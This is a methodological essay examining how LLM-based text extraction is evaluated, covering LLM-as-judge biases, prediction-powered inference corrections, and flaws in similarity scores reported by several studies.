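| Collection and source of triples | Triples per text | Exact-match F1 (out of 100) | Judged supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYT10m, closed extraction | 1.4 | 27.5 | 72.3% |
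| NYT10m, open extraction | 5.8 | 0.0 | 84.0% |
| NYT10m, human labels | 1.4 | – | 84.1% |
| CDR, closed extraction | 10.1 | 58.8 | 64.4% |
| CDR, open extraction | 16.1 | 0.5 | 96.8% |
| CDR, human labels | 10.1 | – | 93.5% |

One output had an F1 of zero but a support rate of 84%. Closed extraction scored higher on F1 but lower on support, partly because a model that must choose from a list may pick a relation the text doesn't state. In one example, the model linked a man to Toronto as the "place founded".

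Support is only one of the five scores, which Jiang and colleagues define as follows:

- *Topical similarity* compares the mix of subjects in the source with the mix in the triples. A topic model gives the source a share *p*ₖ of each topic *k* and the triples a share *q*ₖ, and the score is $e^{-\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)}$. Identical mixes score 1. If a source is half about medicine and half about law, and the triples are 80% about medicine, the score is 0.80.
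- *Uniqueness* is the share of pairs of triples whose embeddings have a cosine similarity below 0.95. If two of three triples are near-duplicates, two of the three pairs pass and the score is 0.67.
- *Factualness* is the share of triples that the source supports, according to the judge model.
- *Granularity* penalises triples that pack several facts together. The judge estimates the number of further splits that each triple allows, and the score is the average of $e^{-\text{splits}}$. A triple that allows none contributes 1, and a triple that allows one contributes 0.37.
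- *Completeness* is the share of the answer key's triples that have a match among the model's triples, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. It needs an answer key, so the researchers treat it as optional.

Of the five metrics, only factualness checks each item against the source, and none measures task validity. Open extraction has little need for such a measure because any relation in the text is acceptable. Jiang and colleagues admit that the results can be unfocused. For example, a triple that records John's age as 16 may be useless in a medical database. They suggest filtering the triples afterwards, but for a task such as finding research challenges, most of the work would be deciding which triples to keep.

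Uniqueness and completeness also don't detect swapped roles. The researchers add the embeddings of a triple's three parts, and the sum is the same in any order, so a triple and its reverse would count as duplicates. Joining the embeddings end to end would avoid this, and a footnote in the paper recommends it for relations where direction matters.

The support rates need careful interpretation because the same model produced and judged the triples. It rejected 15.9% of the human labels in NYT10m. Some of those labels are wrong (for example, annotators mistook the company Barrick Gold for a person who lived in Toronto), but the support rate doesn't show how many of the rejections were the model's own mistakes. The safest reading is that this model accepted open extractions about as often as it accepted human annotations.

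Jiang and colleagues checked their scores against human judgments. Three graduate students in computer science compared pairs of outputs for 100 samples from Wiki20m, a Wikipedia collection. The outputs came from three language models and the human labels. The students' rankings mostly matched those from GenRES, and on factualness the students agreed with one another 82.7% of the time. This is fair evidence that the scores can rank systems, but weaker evidence for the figures of 84.0% and 96.8%, because the students ranked whole outputs from a different collection and did not check the judge's verdicts on single triples.

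### Errors along the way

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tests most of the procedure on a harder kind of text, peer reviews of research papers. The system splits each review into claims, retrieves passages from the reviewed paper, and has a judge label each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine.

Two evaluations compared three extractors on the splitting step. In the first, GPT-5-mini decided whether each extracted claim meant the same as the closest claim in a reference list written by a stronger model. In the second, o4-mini checked the claims without a reference, including whether each made a single assertion and made sense on its own.

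| Extractor | Claims | Precision | Recall | F1 | Single assertion | Makes sense alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenice | 739 | 0.872 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.314 | 0.362 |
| Gemma | 2,464 | 0.868 | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.379 | 0.329 |
| Qwen3-4B | 923 | 0.889 | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.451 | 0.524 |

Gemma performed best when scored against the reference list, and Qwen3-4B performed best when scored without it. The researchers chose Qwen, reasoning that a missing claim only reduces coverage, while a badly formed one makes the verdict that follows unreliable. That makes sense for building a test set, but someone who needs every claim in a review might prefer Gemma.

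Neither ranking is fully secure. The paper credits the reference list to o4-mini in one place and to GPT-5-mini in another. A person rechecked 150 of GPT-5-mini's decisions and agreed with 134, but didn't check the o4-mini scores on which Qwen won. By o4-mini's count, more than half of Qwen's claims still failed the single-assertion test, so with small models the procedure can go wrong at the first step.

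To test the later steps, the researchers took 500 claims from the papers themselves, so that a perfect judge would accept all of them. The best set-up, o4-mini with retrieved passages, accepted 90.4%. The team then inspected 150 errors from five judges. In 83 cases, the judge had the right passage but was too strict, for example rejecting a claim because the passage did not repeat an exact count. In 54, the retrieval step had missed the passage, and in 13 the reply was unreadable. This test can only find wrong rejections, so a judge that accepted everything would get a perfect score.

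Claims from real reviews were much harder to label. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled 800 of them against the papers, and their labels matched for only 57.4%. When the labels differed, a person chose GPT-5-mini's in 49% of cases and Claude's in 40%, and rejected both in most of the rest.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also report that their automated labels matched a human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims. A person had apparently already settled the disputes between the two models, so this figure probably overstates the models' accuracy. When five single judges labelled the same 300 claims with the whole paper in the prompt, the best was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 35.7% for always answering "partially supported".

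Part of that shortfall may come from the evidence rather than the judges. The 300 claims come from a set labeled using the authors' replies to reviewers, which the judges did not see. Labels from the replies and labels from the papers agreed on only 21.9% of the 800 claims. Extracted items should usually be easier to check, because each can normally be traced to a specific passage. But deciding whether a passage describes a research challenge requires interpretation, and judges may have similar trouble with that as they did with the review claims.

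### Trusting a judge without human labels

*TextMineX* tests whether a judge model can replace an answer key for ranking systems. Three judges ranked the triples from five extraction models, and the researchers compared each ranking with one that used human-approved references. They tried a basic prompt, a "fair" prompt that demanded explicit reasoning, and a version of the fair prompt that also shuffled the order of the answers. These are the rank correlations:

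| Judge | Basic prompt | Fair prompt | Fair prompt, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o's perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because there were only five systems to rank and GPT-4o was one of them. A person had selected the reference triples from the outputs of GPT-4o and Llama3-70B, another of the five systems. The reference-based ranking averaged BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and the hallucination rate, so the judge reproduced a ranking based mostly on similarity, the kind of measure that item-level checking is supposed to improve on.

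The researchers then used the GPT-4o judge to pick the best answer for each text. The chosen triples scored 83.93 on the combined measure, which they present as 90% of the best score, 93.24. Llama3-70B achieved that best score without a judge, so on this measure, picking answers with the judge was worse than always using Llama3-70B.

Item-level checking avoids the effect of answer order by showing the judge one item at a time, but other biases remain. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental-hygiene coach, summarises earlier findings that judges recognise and favour their own text. Later work linked this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, and not only to which model family wrote it. Using a judge from another company may therefore only partly remove the bias, because that judge's writing may still resemble the extractor's.

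Self-consistency and agreement between judges are weak substitutes for human labels. In one study described in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated answers to questions about culture. Judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on answer quality, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective scales. Judging support is probably more like rating answer quality, while judging task validity is often more like rating on the subjective scales.

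Judges can also err in either direction. D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025), in *YESciEval*, describe an "optimism bias", a tendency to praise when criticism is due. They planted faults in some answers to science questions, such as a sentence about an Olympic basketball final in an answer about nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean, and had four models grade the answers. They found the judges "unexpectedly fragile" to such changes, and trained a small judge further to make it more critical.

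The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, was too strict, even though it had the official answer to each question. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected another 10.8% that the raters accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that they rejected. As a result, the judge put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while the raters put it at 72.0%. A judge can agree with people on nearly nine items in ten and still misestimate accuracy by ten percentage points if most of its errors are in the same direction.

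#### Learning to predict quality

A model can also learn to estimate the quality of an extraction from examples with known scores. In *Reference-free Evaluation at Inference for NER/NEL over OCRed Historical Texts*, Nguyen, Jatowt and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score attempts at finding names in historical documents and linking them to database entries. Software had converted the scanned pages to text, which introduces errors. The models learned from outputs scored against gold-standard annotations, then predicted scores for new outputs without such annotations. The researchers report reliable estimates on a benchmark in English, French and German.

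A trained predictor reduces the need for annotation but does not remove it. It suits an archive where experts have already annotated some documents. A predictor trained on names in old documents has learned little about contract clauses, for example, so someone would have to test it again on each new kind of material.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Defenders of judge models have a good reply to much of this, which is that evaluators can measure the judge's errors on a small sample and subtract them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists with many machine predictions and few real measurements. Here the predictions are the judge's verdicts and the measurements are human verdicts.

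Let *f* be 1 if the judge accepts an item and 0 if it rejects it, and let *Y* be the human verdict on the same scale. People label *n* items, and the judge labels those and *N* others. The estimate of the true share of right items is:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i)}_{\text{judge's acceptance rate}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)}_{\text{judge's average error}}$$

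Suppose that a model has extracted 5,000 items. People label 200 of them, chosen at random, and the judge's errors resemble those in the study of statutes:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 122 | 2 |
| Judge rejects | 22 | 54 |

The judge accepts 124 of the 200, or 0.62, and people accept 144, or 0.72. The judge's average error is therefore −0.10. If the judge accepts 65% of the other 4,800 items, the corrected estimate is:

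$$\hat{\theta} = 0.65 - (-0.10) = 0.75$$

The 95% confidence interval combines the uncertainty in the two terms. The variance of the judge's errors in the sample is 0.11, and the variance of its verdicts on the other items is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23:

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.11}{200} + \frac{0.23}{4800}} \approx 0.75 \pm 0.05$$

The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 0.72 ± 0.06. Without a judge, people would have to label about 340 items to match the corrected interval. This reduction in labeling is useful but modest, and it grows as the judge makes fewer errors.

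A bad judge can make matters worse. If the judge accepted items by tossing a coin, the correction would still be right on average, but the margin would grow to about 0.09, wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight *λ* that the data determine:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i)\right)$$

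With *λ* = 1 this is the original estimate, and with *λ* = 0 it does not use the judge. A useless judge should get a weight near zero.

#### Why the sample must be random

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about how the judge works, but their basic method requires the labelled and unlabelled items to come from the same population. Choosing which extracted items to label at random ensures this, but labelling the first 200 or the ones that look suspicious does not.

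Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* what happens when the labeled sample has a different share of right items than the full set. In the example above, the judge accepts 85% of right items (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 96% of wrong ones (its *specificity*). Suppose people label only suspicious items, 30% of which are right, and the judge's two rates stay the same. The judge then accepts 28% of the sample, so its average error appears to be only −0.02. The corrected estimate becomes 0.67, well below 0.75.

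Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction that uses the two rates directly. With *p* for the judge's acceptance rate, *q*₁ for its sensitivity and *q*₀ for its specificity:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.65 + 0.964 - 1}{0.964 + 0.847 - 1} \approx 0.76$$

This approach gives 0.76 with either sample, as long as the judge's rates are the same in both, but its margin of error is wider, about 0.06 for the random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. For extraction, the random sample still seems safer, because items that look suspicious to people are probably also harder for the judge, which would change its rates.

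Extracted items also come in groups, since one paper may supply dozens. If people label every item from ten randomly chosen papers, they have ten independent draws rather than several hundred, and the simple interval will be too narrow. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder) extended the method to search engines, where each query also has several results to label, and needed as few as 100 human-annotated queries.

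#### Comparing systems

An uncorrected judge usually makes systems look more alike than they are. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would give an average score of 0.60 to a system that is right half the time and 0.84 to one that is right 90% of the time. The true gap of 0.40 shrinks to 0.24, but the order is still correct.

The ranking of two systems is reliable only if the judge has the same error rates for both. If the judge favours its own output, those rates differ, and applying the same correction to every system won't help. The evaluator then needs a human-checked sample of each system's output. *AutoEval Done Right* applies prediction-powered inference to ranking models, and reports better estimates and narrower confidence intervals than traditional methods.

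Small differences remain hard to establish. Lee and colleagues tested their correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, but the confidence intervals for their win rates were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

These corrections don't change the verdict on any individual item. In the worked example, the judge rejected 76 items, 22 of which were right. Deleting all 76 would leave 124 items, only 2 of them wrong, but would also remove 15% of the right items.

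## What a high score against the closest source sentence shows

Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen's study of research challenges is a good test case for similarity scores because it reports ten of them alongside a human evaluation. The models it used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but most of the problems below come from how the researchers built the comparison and so would also occur with a newer model.

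### How the researchers paired the texts

The researchers split each paper into sentences and sent them to GPT-3.5 in batches of up to 90, because the model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. They asked it for a list of challenges, or the word "None" if the text mentioned none. GPT-3.5 returned an average of 39 statements per paper, each about 11 words long. The researchers asked GPT-4 to remove duplicates from each paper's list and then cut the list to five statements.

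The researchers scored these two stages separately. For extraction, they paired each of GPT-3.5's 34,638 statements with the closest sentence in the source paper. For selection, they paired each of GPT-4's 4,392 statements with the closest statement from GPT-3.5. The same embedding model chose the pairs at both stages.

| Score | Extraction (GPT-3.5 statement and source sentence) | Selection (GPT-4 statement and GPT-3.5 statement) |
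|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.0878 | 0.4571 |
| Edit distance (characters) | 56.8213 | 2.0260 |
| Word error rate | 0.9703 | 0.0591 |
| BLEU (out of 100) | 48.53 | 35.70 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.6822 | 0.9713 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.6554 | 0.9712 |
| METEOR | 0.6058 | 0.9812 |
| BLANC | 0.4345 | 0.6840 |
| BERTScore | 0.9361 | 0.9629 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.6755 | 0.9459 |

None of these scores compares GPT-4's final statements with the papers. If GPT-3.5 invented a challenge and GPT-4 copied it, the copy would get a perfect selection score.

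Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen write that most standard metrics fail to capture what they wanted from the models, and point out that several come from translation or summarisation. They don't present the table as proof of quality, and one version of the paper says they include the scores mainly as a reference for future work. That version also treats exact match, edit distance and word error rate as signs of how much the models paraphrased, which is a sensible use of them.

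They put more trust in cosine distance, arguing that a good extractor should produce statements close in meaning to the source, so most distances should be small. The average distance for extraction was 0.075, and three-quarters of the statements were below about 0.11. They also note that a statement without a close match may still be valid, because GPT-3.5 may have paraphrased or summarised the text.

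### The extraction scores

The exact-match score means that about 3,040 of GPT-3.5's statements were identical to a source sentence. The other scores are harder to interpret, partly because the paper doesn't specify which text in each pair served as the reference.

As a simplified example, suppose GPT-3.5 copied 11 consecutive words from a 22-word sentence. The next table shows the scores for comparing the copied text with the full sentence in both directions.

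| Score | Reported average | Sentence as reference | Statement as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Word error rate | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| BLEU | 48.5 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| METEOR | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The reported word error rate and BLEU are closer to the figures with the statement as the reference, while METEOR is closer to the figure with the source sentence as the reference. The researchers may have given the two texts to different tools in different orders, but that is only a guess, since real pairs vary a lot. A few very short source "sentences", such as headings, could also have raised the average word error rate. The ROUGE scores show that the paired texts share many words, so a word error rate of 0.97 does not mean that GPT-3.5 got nearly every word wrong.

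The paper prints five pairs from the paper on personal data that supplied the earlier examples. Their ROUGE-1 F1 scores, worked out by hand, are:

| Extracted statement | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|
| Reimagining relationships with technology through self-discovery | 0.16 |
| Appropriation and ownership of personal data | 0.17 |
| Power dynamics embedded in corporately controlled data | 0.61 |
| Emotional labor and affective positioning in autospeculation | 0.29 |
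| Polyvocality and the need to elevate diverse voices in autospeculation | 0.30 |

The five example pairs average 0.30, less than half the reported average of 0.68. Five pairs from one paper can't show that the reported figure is wrong, and this paper's unusual vocabulary may have led GPT-3.5 to paraphrase more. Still, the examples make the output look less similar to the source than the reported average does.

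The scores are also weak evidence of whether a statement is a research challenge. The source sentence about power dynamics describes what the paper's method draws attention to, and the one about emotional labour describes an experience of working with the data. Only the last source sentence poses an open question, "whose voices should autospeculation elevate?", and the statement matched to it gets less than half the score of the statement about power dynamics. The surrounding text might present the other topics as challenges too, but readers couldn't tell that from the scores.

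Rescaling with the baseline for the default English model lowers the BERTScore of 0.936 to 0.62 and the selection score of 0.963 to 0.78. The study may have used a different model. BERTScore's software prints a code that identifies the model and settings (*bert score*), but the table doesn't include it.

### The selection scores contradict one another

Selection should be the easy case, because GPT-4 only had to choose statements from a list. The researchers report that it copied 4,333 statements verbatim and reworded 60, which adds up to one more than the total of 4,392. So about 98.6% should be exact copies.

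If so, those copies alone would raise the average exact match, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore scores to at least 0.986, even if every other pair scored zero. The reported averages are all lower, at 0.457, 0.971 and 0.963.

Small differences in formatting could explain most of this gap. Under exact matching, 54.3% of the pairs differed. If those pairs produced all of the 0.0591 word error rate, their average would be 0.0591/0.543, or about 0.11, roughly one word in an 11-word statement. The same calculation gives an average edit distance of 3.7 characters. A capital letter, a full stop or a list number would cause differences of about this size, and the 60 reworded statements would account for some of the rest. The researchers may have ignored formatting differences when they counted verbatim copies, while the exact-match software did not.

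Formatting can't explain BLEU, which falls from 48.53 for extraction to 35.70 for selection, while METEOR rises from 0.6058 to 0.9812. Suppose that two 11-word statements differ only in their first word. Ten of the 11 single words still match, along with nine of the ten two-word runs, eight of the nine three-word runs and seven of the eight four-word runs:

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{10}{11} \cdot \tfrac{9}{10} \cdot \tfrac{8}{9} \cdot \tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\tfrac{7}{11}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.89$$

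If 45.7% of the pairs were identical and all the others differed in this way, the average would be about 94 out of 100. A change in the middle of a statement breaks more runs of words and lowers its BLEU to 0.70, but if all the other pairs differed that way, the average would still be about 84.

No edits could produce a BLEU of 35.70 if the exact-match score is right. Identical statements of four or more words have a BLEU of 100. Since 45.7% of the pairs were identical, the average should be at least about 45.7 even if all the others scored zero. A few statements may have been too short to contain a four-word run, but with an average length of 11 words there can't have been many. Computing BLEU over the whole collection wouldn't explain the low score either, because texts that differ by an average of two characters have almost the same length and so get almost no brevity penalty.

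The two BLEU figures don't appear to be in the wrong columns either. Even a selection score of 48.53 would require the non-identical pairs to average about 5 out of 100, whereas changing one word typically leaves a score of 70 to 89.

Two versions of the paper give the same figures and explain neither the low exact-match score nor the fall in BLEU. The project page, *Research Challenges in HCI*, has an interactive map of the challenges but no scoring code. The most likely cause is an error in calculating BLEU or in copying the result into the table. Until someone recomputes the scores, the selection BLEU isn't reliable evidence about GPT-4, and the extraction BLEU is also doubtful because it probably came from the same code.

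### How closest-sentence matching affects the scores

Correcting the arithmetic would leave the problems that come from choosing a separate reference for every output.

#### The best of many sentences

The highest of many similarity scores will usually be fairly high, even when no sentence is related to the output. Suppose the cosine similarities between a statement and unrelated sentences follow a bell curve with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.12. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the sentences as independent.

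| Sentences to choose from | Expected highest similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.66 |

Sentences in a real paper share a subject, so their similarity scores would be higher to begin with and less independent of one another. But the highest score still tends to rise with the number of sentences, which favours outputs from long documents. An evaluator who compares extraction from short abstracts with extraction from full papers could find higher scores for the full papers just because they contain more sentences.

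The study's average distance of 0.075 equals a similarity of 0.925. This is far above anything in the table, so picking the best of many sentences probably doesn't account for all of it, and GPT-3.5 seems to have stayed close to the text. Without a comparison, we can't tell how much of the 0.925 comes from picking the best sentence.

GPT-3.5 worked on one batch at a time, but the software searched the whole paper for the closest sentence. A statement from the first batch could therefore be paired with a sentence from the last batch, which GPT-3.5 had not yet received. A stricter method would search only the batch the statement came from.

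#### Embeddings choose the pair and then score it

The researchers used cosine similarity to match each statement to its closest source sentence, then reported the cosine distance between the two as a finding. Each distance is therefore the smallest available. If the embedding model mistakenly places a statement near an unrelated sentence, the software picks that sentence because of the mistake and records a small distance.

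A second metric would expose some of these mistakes. BLEU would give a low score to a pair whose embeddings were close but whose words differed. Such a pair could also be a good paraphrase, so the evaluator would have to read it to check. BERTScore is a weaker check because it also relies on embeddings, and tests with planted errors have shown that it often misses reversed meanings and changed numbers.

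#### Statements that combine several sentences

A paper may describe a research challenge over several sentences, such as one that names a problem and another that explains why existing solutions fail. Closest-sentence matching compares the extracted statement with only one of them.

Take the two unsolved problems in the fall-detection example, and suppose that a model keeps the source wording:

| Statement | Best ROUGE-1 F1 |
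|---|---|
| How to detect a fall in the shower | 0.84 |
| How to alert neighbours without revealing where the wearer lives | 0.83 |
| How to detect a fall in the shower and alert neighbours without revealing where the wearer lives | 0.65 |

The combined statement adds only the word "and", but it scores much lower because about half of it comes from a different sentence. A model that connected ideas across a paper would score lower for the same reason, even though connecting ideas may be the most useful thing a model can do when it extracts research challenges.

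The source sentence closest to the statement about "polyvocality" contains neither that word nor "diverse". GPT-3.5 probably took them from other parts of the paper or summarised a longer passage. Matching each statement with two or three sentences would reduce the penalty for drawing on more than one sentence, but it would also give unsupported statements more text to match.

#### Sentences that answer a different question

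Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen acknowledge the most serious problem, which is that the model could have picked random sentences from the papers. Such a model would have an exact match of 1, a word error rate of 0, a ROUGE-1 of 1 and a cosine distance of 0. It would beat GPT-3.5 on all of these measures, even though it chose sentences without regard to whether they described research challenges.

The actual output contains a milder case. The researchers found 317 statements, about 0.9% of the total, that were not challenges but remarks such as "Challenges not mentioned in the text." Simple text filters could remove them, but the average scores would barely change. If these remarks had an average ROUGE-1 of only 0.20, removing them would raise the overall average from 0.682 to 0.687.

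The selection prompt instructed GPT-4 to keep the most important challenges, and one version of the paper adds that it should consider current trends in the field, potential impact and novelty. Similarity to a source sentence doesn't measure importance, so a perfect copy of a trivial statement gets the same selection score as a perfect copy of an important one.

The scores also don't reflect challenges that the models missed, because every pair starts from something a model returned. If the researchers averaged over all statements, papers with long lists also had more weight, and the paper with 198 statements counted 66 times as much as the one with 3.

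### Matching the same statements to a different paper

An evaluator could measure how much of a similarity score is specific to the right document by repeating the search in the wrong one:

1. Find the closest sentence to each statement in its own paper and record the similarity.
2. Choose another paper at random, with about the same number of sentences, and find the closest sentence to the same statement there.
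3. Compare the two similarities for every statement, and report the averages and the share of statements that match their own paper better.
4. Repeat the search with a paper on the same subject, which is a harder test because the two papers share a vocabulary.

Comparing against the wrong paper resembles the baseline that Zhang and colleagues built for BERTScore from a million random pairs of sentences for each language and model. Their baseline would be too low here because it averages the scores of random pairs, while closest-sentence matching takes the best score from hundreds. The wrong paper has to have the same chance of producing a good match. The random references in *RECOM* served a similar purpose.

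The same formula as for rescaling BERTScore then puts the result on a clearer scale:

$$\text{adjusted similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{other}}}{1 - s_{\text{other}}}$$

If the average similarity were 0.925 for the right paper and 0.55 for the wrong one, the adjusted figure would be 0.83, which would be good evidence that the statements depend on their own papers. If the wrong paper scored 0.85 instead, the adjusted figure would drop to 0.50. Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen report no such comparison, so either result is possible.

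The results for individual challenges would also be useful, because a small difference between the two searches would identify generic statements that a model could have written without reading the paper. For example, the study's random sample includes a challenge about dealing with ethical concerns when conducting HCI research "in the wild", and many papers at the conference could contain a similar sentence. Another challenge in the sample, about how physics-aware avatars affect performance in virtual reality, should match few papers besides its own.

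This control wouldn't detect a statement that is faithful to the paper but isn't a challenge. "They charged it every night" matches the fall-detection text much better than it would match a paper on avatars, but it isn't an unsolved problem. To test for this, the evaluator could have the same model shorten random sentences from each paper to about 11 words, then score these decoys against the paper. If the decoys scored as high as the extracted challenges, the score wouldn't indicate whether a statement is a challenge.

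### The human evaluation

The study's human evaluation covers some of what the similarity scores don't measure. For a random sample of 45 papers, the researchers compared GPT-4's lists with lists that the postdoctoral researcher had written without seeing GPT-4's. They judged whether the two lists for each paper matched and whether GPT-4's list consisted of potential research challenges. The sample contains about 225 of GPT-4's statements but none of the roughly 30,000 that GPT-4 discarded, so it can't validate the extraction scores.

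The headline results are two values of Cohen's kappa, 0.97 for whether the statements were potential challenges and 0.86 for whether the lists matched. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

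One rater found that the lists matched for 65.9% of the papers, and the other for 63.6%. These percentages fit 29 and 28 papers out of 44, but no whole number of papers out of 45. One paper seems to have dropped out, and neither version of the paper that prints the score table explains why. If the raters disagreed on three of the 44 papers, *p*ₒ would be 41/44, or 0.932, and *p*ₑ would be:

$$p_e = \frac{29}{44} \cdot \frac{28}{44} + \frac{15}{44} \cdot \frac{16}{44} \approx 0.543$$

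Kappa would then be 0.85, close to the reported 0.86. So the raters agreed about nearly every paper, including those where they thought GPT-4's list did not match. A reader who interpreted 0.86 as the share of matching lists would overestimate that share by about 20 percentage points.

#### Plausible statements

The kappa of 0.97 measures how closely the two raters agreed, not the share of statements that were research challenges. Two raters who accepted the same 90 of 100 statements and rejected the other ten would have a kappa of 1, even if 30 of the accepted statements were wrong. Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen write that both raters agreed almost perfectly that the statements were potential challenges, but they report only the kappa, not the share of statements the raters accepted.

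It is also unclear what the raters were counting. If they gave each of the 45 lists a yes-or-no verdict, a kappa of 0.97 would be impossible, because kappa is 1 when they agree on every list and at most 0.956 when they disagree on even one. They may have judged individual statements instead, or used more than two categories.

The researchers deliberately set a low standard for passing by asking only whether each statement could be a challenge for HCI. They are not experts in every area of the field, and they say that checking each statement properly would require deep knowledge of many specialties. A sensible challenge would therefore pass even if the paper never mentioned it. The result is fair evidence that GPT-4's lists read like research challenges, but it doesn't show much about whether the papers support them.

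#### Matching lists

Comparing GPT-4's list with the postdoctoral researcher's is a stricter test. The raters counted two lists as equivalent if at least three of GPT-4's statements matched one in the human list in wording or meaning. One version of the paper describes the lists for about two-thirds of the papers as matching "well", and another as matching "perfectly". Only "well" fits the rule, because a list could pass with two of its five statements unmatched.

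The rule leaves a wide range for the share of individual statements that matched. For the rater who accepted 29 of 44 lists, assuming five statements per list, that share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. It would be 40% (87 of 220 statements) if each accepted list had exactly three matches and each rejected list had none, and 80% (175 of 220) if each accepted list had five matches and each rejected list had two. Sampling adds more uncertainty, because with 44 papers the 95% confidence interval for the share of matching lists is roughly 52% to 80%.

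The human lists also had up to 21 items, which gave GPT-4's five statements more chances to find a counterpart.

Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen argue that the unmatched lists aren't necessarily wrong. The postdoctoral researcher concentrated on the abstract, introduction and discussion, while GPT-3.5 processed the full text. For a paper on chatbots in public health, the human list covered only public health challenges, while GPT-4 added broader ones such as protecting user data. In another case, GPT-4 included a risk missing from the human list, that clinicians lose skills when they use AI.

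These are good reasons not to treat every mismatch as an error by GPT-4. They also make the matches weaker evidence, since a tired annotator who sometimes scanned the headlines is less reliable than a careful one. Someone would have to check the unmatched statements against the papers to find out how many were right.

#### Hallucinations

The researchers found no evidence of hallucinations in the sample. A few statements looked suspicious at first, but the researchers traced the two they give as examples to the papers. One was about scalability for large text collections and came from a paper's limitations section. The other was about bias in model-generated implications.

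This is the study's best evidence of faithfulness, because the researchers checked statements against the source text. If they had checked all 225 or so statements perfectly and found no hallucinations, the 95% upper limit for the true hallucination rate would be about 1.3%, assuming the errors are independent. But they describe checking statements that looked suspicious. An invented challenge that suited the paper's subject, like the one about falls on the stairs, might not have looked suspicious.

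The sample could also have shown whether the similarity scores were useful. The researchers could have scored GPT-4's statements against the sampled papers and compared the scores of the 29 or so lists that matched with those of the rest. They report similarity scores only for the whole collection, so the published results don't show whether better lists had higher scores.

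## Whether the scoring method changes which system looks better

Defenders of rough metrics argue that a metric may rank systems correctly even if it gives every system the wrong score. Evaluators can test this on tasks with an answer key by scoring the same outputs under several rules and comparing the rankings.

As with a biased proxy reference, a scoring rule that shifts every system's score by the same amount does not change the ranking. The ranking changes only if the rule raises the weaker system's score relative to the stronger system's by more than the stronger system's lead.

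### Exact and fuzzy matching of product details

In July 2026, *Beyond Exact Match* compared two scoring rules on 200 products from MAVE, a public collection of labelled product descriptions. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the brand, colour, size and material of each product under four different prompts, which gave 6,400 predictions. Exact matching ignored only capital letters and stray spaces. Fuzzy matching looked for the stretch of the longer string that best fitted the shorter one, and accepted the pair if the two were at least 80% similar. These are the reported F1 scores:

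| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, exact | Gemini, exact | GPT-4o-mini, fuzzy | Gemini, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.494 | 0.493 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Three worked examples | 0.495 | 0.556 | 0.618 | 0.639 |
| Output format spelled out | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| Definitions of each attribute | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Average | 0.496 | 0.513 | 0.617 | 0.622 |

In the paper's main result, changing the matching rule moved F1 by 0.121, changing the prompt moved it by up to 0.024, and changing the model moved it by 0.005. The paper concludes that the evaluation method matters far more than the choice of model.

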